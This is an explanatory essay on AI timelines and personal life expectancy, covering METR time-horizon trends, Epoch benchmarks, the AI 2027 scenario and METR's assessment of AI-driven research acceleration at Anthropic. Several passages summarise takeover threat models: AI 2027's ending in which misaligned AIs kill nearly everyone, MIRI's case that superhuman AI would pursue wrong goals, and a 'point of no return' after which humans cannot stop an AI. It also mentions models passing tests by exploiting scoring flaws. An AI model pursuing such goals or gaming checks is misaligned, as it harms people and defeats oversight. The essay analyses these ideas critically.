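# AI timelines and life expectancy: do recent capability gains make decades of further life unlikely?

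## The claim and the steps it depends on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as doing nearly all the mental work that people do. Such forecasts are about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip humans, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. More recently, people have applied these forecasts to their own lives. Some say AI is improving so fast that a healthy young adult should not count on living several more decades.

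People who make this claim mean it literally. A writer on the internet forum LessWrong turned 26 and called the resulting essay *Today might be my last birthday*. Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) that Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. Both fear that a superhuman AI will kill everyone, not that they will fall ill or become poor after AI takes the jobs. The birthday essay bases this fear on the pace of AI progress. The writer began to expect a general machine intelligence after seeing GPT-2, a language model from 2019. AI now finds hundreds of new software flaws, which the writer had long treated as a sign that general machine intelligence was near.

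Both belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members wanted to reason better, and they were arguing about the dangers of superhuman AI long before chatbots made it a public subject. They also like to put numbers on their beliefs and publish them, so they will eventually ask what an AI forecast means for their own plans, such as a pension. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI for a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, have published their estimates so often that its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) could trace their changing dates back to 2018 and 2021.

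Few people outside the community ("normies") take the warnings very seriously, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile history, treats them as one of the community's salvation stories. That is a point about the believers and doesn't affect whether their argument is right. Lifland, who is inside the community, has raised a more useful caution. He used to discount short timelines because people who take up AI safety are selected for believing in them. If he is right, agreement among rationalists is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, asked fellow members to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels much like 2025. The essay likens the community's talk of AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise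 forever.

### Four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capabilities have grown exponentially.
2. The growth will continue until AI reaches a transformative level, within years.
3. Such AI will probably kill most people or everyone.
4. So decades of further life are unlikely, even for the young and healthy.

The exponential growth has already happened, so researchers can check it against data, but they can dispute what the data mean. Scores on AI tests may rise quickly while the ability to do a whole job rises slowly, so this step in the argument is only as strong as the link between test scores and that ability.

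Past data cannot guarantee that the growth will continue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. That supports extrapolating for a few years, but the project's forecasters say they would not confidently extend even their favourite trend for thirty. AI that does AI research could speed progress up, and shortages of chips, money, energy or skilled people could slow it down. Whether this step holds depends on which effect is stronger.

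Capability trends cannot settle whether advanced AI would kill people. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, bases the claim that it would on four propositions: AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, an AI far above that level will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building such an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. Fast progress supports this reasoning only indirectly, by leaving less time to find safer methods. The four propositions also leave out a condition stated in the essay, which predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present methods and understanding, and holds that governments could still prevent that. The quantity to estimate is therefore the conditional risk of death, which is the probability that a person dies because of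 advanced AI, given that it arrives.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, separates when advanced AI arrives from whether people survive it. It presents the argument as a story in which AI automates coding, then AI research, then improves itself until it far surpasses people. The story then has two endings. In one, the leading company races on, and AIs with goals of their own eventually kill almost everybody. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives. The technology arrives at about the same time in both. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team had tried to write a happy ending that depended less on luck but could not make one seem realistic. That is evidence of what the team believes about step three, but it has no bearing on when the technology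 will arrive.

Two steps can each be likely while a conclusion that depends on both is unlikely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving in some period, and that a person would have a 60% chance of dying from it if it did. The chance of dying from AI is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Getting from an arrival date to the chance of being alive in a given year also requires knowing how the probability of arrival is spread over the years before it, and adding the ordinary risks of dying.

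### Which milestone?

The terms "a transformative level" and "such AI" in the argument have no agreed meaning. Forecasters use several milestones, and these five matter most.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
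| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did |

AC and SAR describe what happens inside an AI company. The difference between them is what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI could write all of a company's code and still lack this skill. A company could also reach either milestone before anything had changed for nurses, lawyers or builders.

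AGI is the hardest of the five to define. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, defines it in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term. Its nearest substitute is TED-AI, short for "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's model, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. For superintelligence, the project requires an AI to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. If the best human were four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would be twelve above it.

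The term "transformative AI" differs from the others because it is defined by effects, which depend on laws, customers and factories as well as on the AI itself. Its usage also varies. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord reserved the term for AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. An AI could match the industrial revolution's impact and still not meet his definition because it couldn't take over the world.

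So the years two people name may not show whether they disagree. Wording alone can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

Alexander treats the times between milestones as separate unknowns. One is the time from AI that could do most knowledge work to AI that actually does half of it. Another is the time until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields. A third is the time until what he calls the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. That point matters most to someone wondering about the next few decades, but the table omits it. A forecast of AC or AGI can inform an estimate of survival only when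 these intervals are added.

### A date is a distribution

Even with the milestone fixed, no serious forecaster puts all the probability on a single year. Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. It usually has a long tail of later dates, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades or centuries late. Alexander attributes the tail of his own distribution mainly to a residual worry that he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

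Here is a made-up forecast of that shape, cut down to seven possible arrival times.

| Years from now | Probability | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 12 | 15% | 75% |
| 20 | 10% | 85% |
| 40 | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely date, here three years from now. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, here eight years from now. The mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability, here 15.75 years from now. All three summarize the same belief. The mode sounds the most alarming, but this forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the date will pass without the event. The mean depends heavily on the tail. Moving the last 5% of the probability from 100 years to 300 raises the mean to 25.75 years but doesn't change the mode or the median. If the forecaster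 allows any chance that the AI never arrives, the mean has no finite value. People usually quote medians for this reason.

News coverage has already confused these summaries. The title of *AI 2027* named a year that the team considered about the most likely, though some members' medians were later. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old modal year with a new figure calculated from median settings. The project had moved its dates back somewhat, but part of the delay in the headlines came from the change of statistic. Readers could misread Alexander's numbers in the same way, since the scenario he considers most likely has AGI arriving before his median date.

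Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that single dates are a poor guide to planning for this reason, and that it is better to keep the whole spread in view. Estimating life expectancy all but requires the whole spread, so the right-hand column of the table is the one that matters here. Someone who hopes to live another forty years needs to know the chance of arrival by each year along the way.

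### Doubling times and straight lines

The argument's first two steps depend on the word "exponential", which in ordinary speech often just means "fast". A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every d years (its doubling time), then after t years it is N₀ × 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of six months, it grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years.

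On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat and then shoots upwards. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by multiplication, so the climb from 1 to 2 takes as much room as the climb from 512 to 1,024. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this chart because each doubling has the same height and takes the same time. In algebra, the line is log₂N = log₂N₀ + t/d, with slope 1/d, where d is the doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking.

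The date at which a capability trend reaches a milestone depends on the level of capability the milestone requires as well as on the rate of growth, and often nobody knows the required level. This problem affects forecasts based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a stated reliability. Kokotajlo is unsure whether fully automated coding requires a horizon of one month or a hundred years. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or slightly more than ten doublings. That uncertainty shifts the forecast date by about five years if the horizon doubles every six months, and by about ten if it doubles every year.

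## The case for short timelines from measured trends

The best-known evidence that AI capabilities have grown exponentially is a chart by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) that plots each leading AI model's time horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line that begins with GPT-2 in 2019 and has been steeper since about 2024. If the trend continued for a few more years, AI would be able to complete software projects that now take a person months or years.

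### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests give a percentage score, which is hard to translate into an amount of work. METR instead uses human working time as its unit. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) When nobody has completed a task, METR usually uses an expert's estimate.

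METR then gives an AI model the same tasks, with much the same instructions and tools. It runs the model about six times on each task, and software scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

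Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR estimates the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

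For an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts pass rates of 91% on 15-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is about 71 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. It could therefore be called a "12-hour" or a "one-hour" model, depending on how much failure its user will accept.

Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) notes that, as a result, a model that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

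The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelancers, and somebody who already knew the code would need less time.

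### From fifty minutes to a working week

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, predicted that AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend held for another two to four years.

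The trend then sped up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, gave 131 days for models released since 2023.

| Published | Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Doubling time |
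|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161) |
| February 2026, corrected in March | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 16 h or more | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | About a working week | About 3.6 months |

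The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks. METR first published a figure of about 14.5 hours. It then found that its software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. By May the suite was too easy to measure the best models, and METR added Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

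The update of 20 November 2026 was meant to fix this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks on which the models did worse. The two headline figures in the last row of the table come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The horizon of "about a work week" is less precise than the earlier figures, and I would not treat it as accurate to the hour.

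Even so, the best models' time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours. METR forecast that models would manage week-long tasks in two to four years, and at least for software, they did so in less than two.

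Part of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR moved to the January 2026 suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. Older models scored lower on the new tasks (one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6) and newer ones scored higher (GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214), which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement, but changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, which is a large effect.

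### Extending the line

If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, it will reach a milestone H in d × log₂(H/H₀) months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so starting from 40 hours, a one-year horizon is 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings away (log₂50 ≈ 5.6). That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, until the middle of 2028, or about 40 months at seven months per doubling, until early 2030.

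| Horizon the milestone needs | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
| A hundred working years | 12.3 | 44 | 86 |

This is the simplest quantitative case for short timelines, and it is strong. Kokotajlo's range for the horizon that fully automated coding requires, from one month to a hundred years, covers the whole table. Even the latest date, in the bottom right-hand corner, is early 2034, when someone who is 25 today would be 32.

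The arithmetic assumes that the trend continues throughout the periods in the table. One rule of thumb is that a trend lasts about as long again as it already has. This trend goes back to 2019, so 20 or 40 more months would be a modest extension. The faster rate has a record of only about three years, so 44 months is a larger extension relative to its record.

It also assumes that a 50% success rate is good enough. If the milestone needs 80% reliability, and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as in the imaginary model above, the starting point is four hours. That adds 3.3 doublings to every row, or 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one.

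The most important assumption is that reaching some finite horizon amounts to reaching the milestone. A one-year horizon on METR's tasks would mean that an AI has an even chance of finishing a self-contained, computer-checkable software project that would take a capable newcomer a year. Nobody has shown that an AI with this ability would be an Automated Coder, let alone AGI, so treating the table's dates as dates for the milestone requires a separate argument. If the milestone depends on something the tasks leave out, such as judging which project is worth starting, no number of doublings on this chart guarantees it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter than the extrapolations imply.

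### How errors in the measurements affect the dates

The horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. Replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives also lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%.

In one of METR's checks, improving a model's results shortened its estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which made the fitted logistic curve shallower. METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve could now drop more steeply. In another check, METR left out the tasks it had made public, and the same model's horizon fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for almost all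 of that drop. Opus 4.6 passed one of them on every attempt, whereas the previous model had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

Errors this large matter less here than in most forecasts because growth is exponential. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. METR calculated in 2025 that a tenfold error in the horizons would shift arrival dates by only about two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the shift is one year. Even the full interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months.

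Outsiders have had most reason to question the human times in METR's method. The January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's analysis found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published nine days after the November update, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises them by 28% to 47%.

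A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the forecast date for a one-year horizon by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. A 10% change in the doubling time moves that date by two to four months.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more worrying, because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one that the available data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and true growth is faster than measured. Noise probably has the opposite effect, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates. METR suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

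Doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, to five hours. The best models crossed this range in 2024, between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the steep rise in horizons in that period probably came from the tasks. But outside this range Fithian found a nearly straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and horizons have kept doubling quickly since the best models passed 30 minutes.

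The 80% horizons are less well supported. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, concluded that METR overstated them roughly tenfold. Its explanation was that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the success rate on a randomly chosen task. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about five minutes, compared with METR's 42. METR's researchers answered that their curve already includes both hard and easy tasks, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated guessed task lengths as measured ones. The author withdrew part of the explanation but kept the low estimate. The two models' horizons differ by a factor of about 20, but by the reanalysis's own estimate, the disagreement shifts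 the forecast by no more than about a year.

### What other tests show

A trend measured on one organization's tasks could be specific to those tasks. The closest thing to an independent replication uses WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to these problems and finds that time horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8).

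No human had done the tasks, so the benchmark's creator asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower. Adjusting the horizons to match those estimates brings them close to METR's and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. The horizon lengths are therefore unreliable, but the growth rate is again about the same.

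Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch put the usual rise in the best score since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At the usual rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. Over the 15 months since GPT-5, the best score has risen 24 points, or about 19 a year. The index has no concrete unit such as hours of work, so the scores don't show how much more a model at 174 can do than one at 150, but the index draws on far more tests than METR's chart does.

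Progress in mathematics has been even more abrupt. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its set of the hardest mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The result shows how quickly AI can go from solving few of a test's problems to solving nearly all of them. But scores can't grow exponentially because they are capped at 100%, and they can't be used to forecast further progress once a model reaches the top.

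Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also tests directly whether progress sped up. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. It fits each curve to the early data, checks its predictions against later data, then adds another data point and repeats the process. This is a better test than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

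Three of the measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit them best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused on in training. The data also included only about a year of models from before the change, which makes a break hard to detect. The WeirdML horizons still rose steeply. But the exception matters for the case for short timelines, because the measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding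 correct ones. The speed-up may be much smaller elsewhere.

### Does the line bend upwards?

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. Some of the shortest forecasts depend on this kind of growth, including part of the original forecast behind *AI 2027*.

METR's researchers found in March 2025 that an exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale, fitted the horizons since 2019 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that disputed the 80% horizons, found that four curves fitted the newer data about equally well, among them a straight line, an accelerating curve and one that levels off. The average date for a horizon of 125 years was July 2032 on the straight line and December 2029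 on the accelerating curve, while the curve that levels off almost never reached even one month. In a model where the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date, the data left the assumed date almost unchanged, so that model did not help either.

So the choice has to come from arguments about AI, and *AI 2027* made one. Its April 2025 model predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at the leading company do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend and gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth. In June, a physicist who writes as titotal objected that this weight was poorly justified, that the model matched past data badly when run backwards, and that many other curves fitted just as well. Titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on such a model and would do better with plans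 that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The forecasters accepted some of this criticism. According to AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal had found a bug that by itself moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Fixing it, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of their own, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters blamed the model's poor match with the past largely on the bug. The superexponential version fitted much better once the bug was fixed, though they admitted this was luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

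They still defended the possibility that horizon growth will become faster than exponential, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon when measured against people, and a quantity that only doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. AI Futures Notes adds that going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one probably takes less new skill than going from one minute to two, because very long tasks draw on the same few abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes.

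The argument about infinite horizons is sound given its premises, but it doesn't establish when the trend will bend upwards. The line could stay straight past a week, a year or a century and still turn upwards later. The argument also depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. If a task's length is instead the number of steps it contains, an infinite horizon seems absurd, since there is always a longer task. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much a measured horizon can depend on human performance. People fail more often as tasks get longer, and once an AI's success rate falls no faster than theirs, its horizon relative to them can become enormous. That horizon would shrink again if the people were better motivated.

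Epoch AI's result suggests that the growth rate may have risen once, rather than staying constant or rising steadily. Two straight lines with a break between them predicted its three accelerating measures best. A one-time rise, which happens when companies adopt a new method, gives no reason to expect further rises. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test does not rule out continuing acceleration.

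A rise in the growth rate can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 revision, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster rate to reinforcement learning, training in which a model gets rewards for success. Companies can increase spending on this training much faster than their total computing budgets until it takes up a sizable share of them, so the paper predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year. AI that speeds up its own development could prevent the slowdown entirely.

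The shape of the trend matters more for distant milestones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. A one-year horizon then arrives in about 16 months, instead of 20 with a constant doubling time, and a hundred-year horizon in about 26 months instead of 44. An infinite horizon arrives in 36 months. The choice of curve therefore moves the forecast by only about 4 months if a one-year horizon is enough for transformative AI, but by about 18 months if it takes a hundred-year horizon.

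## The case for short timelines from AI speeding up AI research

Extending a straight trend line assumes that the causes of past progress will continue at the same rate. For most of the period on METR's chart, progress came from human researchers using more computing power each year. If AI now does part of their research, better AI arrives sooner and can do a larger part, so a trend fitted to the years of human research will understate future progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, mentions economic models in which this feedback loop compresses many years of progress into months.

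An invented example shows how much the loop could shorten timelines. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace of progress. If AI has permanently doubled the pace, the milestone is three years away. If the pace instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next two take six months and the last two take three months. The milestone is then 21 months away.

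The loop can also die out. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and a limited supply of chips restricts how many ideas they can test. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than these two things slow it down.

A company's staff can also get far more done without its models improving much faster. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period, and it rises much less than labour uplift.

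### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, trying to measure the pace of progress there. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models itself.

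METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The assessment's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
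|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress at its old pace in one year. The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of question difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives to that assumption fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

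The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. That percentage is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

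Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The feedback argument depends heavily on that finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

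Anthropic's public statements about its progress had been more cautious than its private ones, even though an AI company might want to exaggerate. In August, it publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

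### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more, using only the public version of METR's report.

She starts with effective compute, a measure of capability that combines the amount of computing power in a model's training with the efficiency of the training methods. A discovery that gets the same result from half the computing power is as good as twice the chips, so Anthropic has called such discoveries "compute multipliers". Let C be training compute and A the combined effect of all the multipliers so far. Effective compute is then E = A × C, and the growth rates add up:

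g_E = g_A + g_C

Suppose AI speeds up the discovery of multipliers while training compute grows at its old rate. For g_E to double, g_A has to rise to 2g_A + g_C, which is 2 + g_C/g_A times its old value. That factor is 3 if training compute and multipliers used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if multipliers contributed twice as much. Cotra also gets about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

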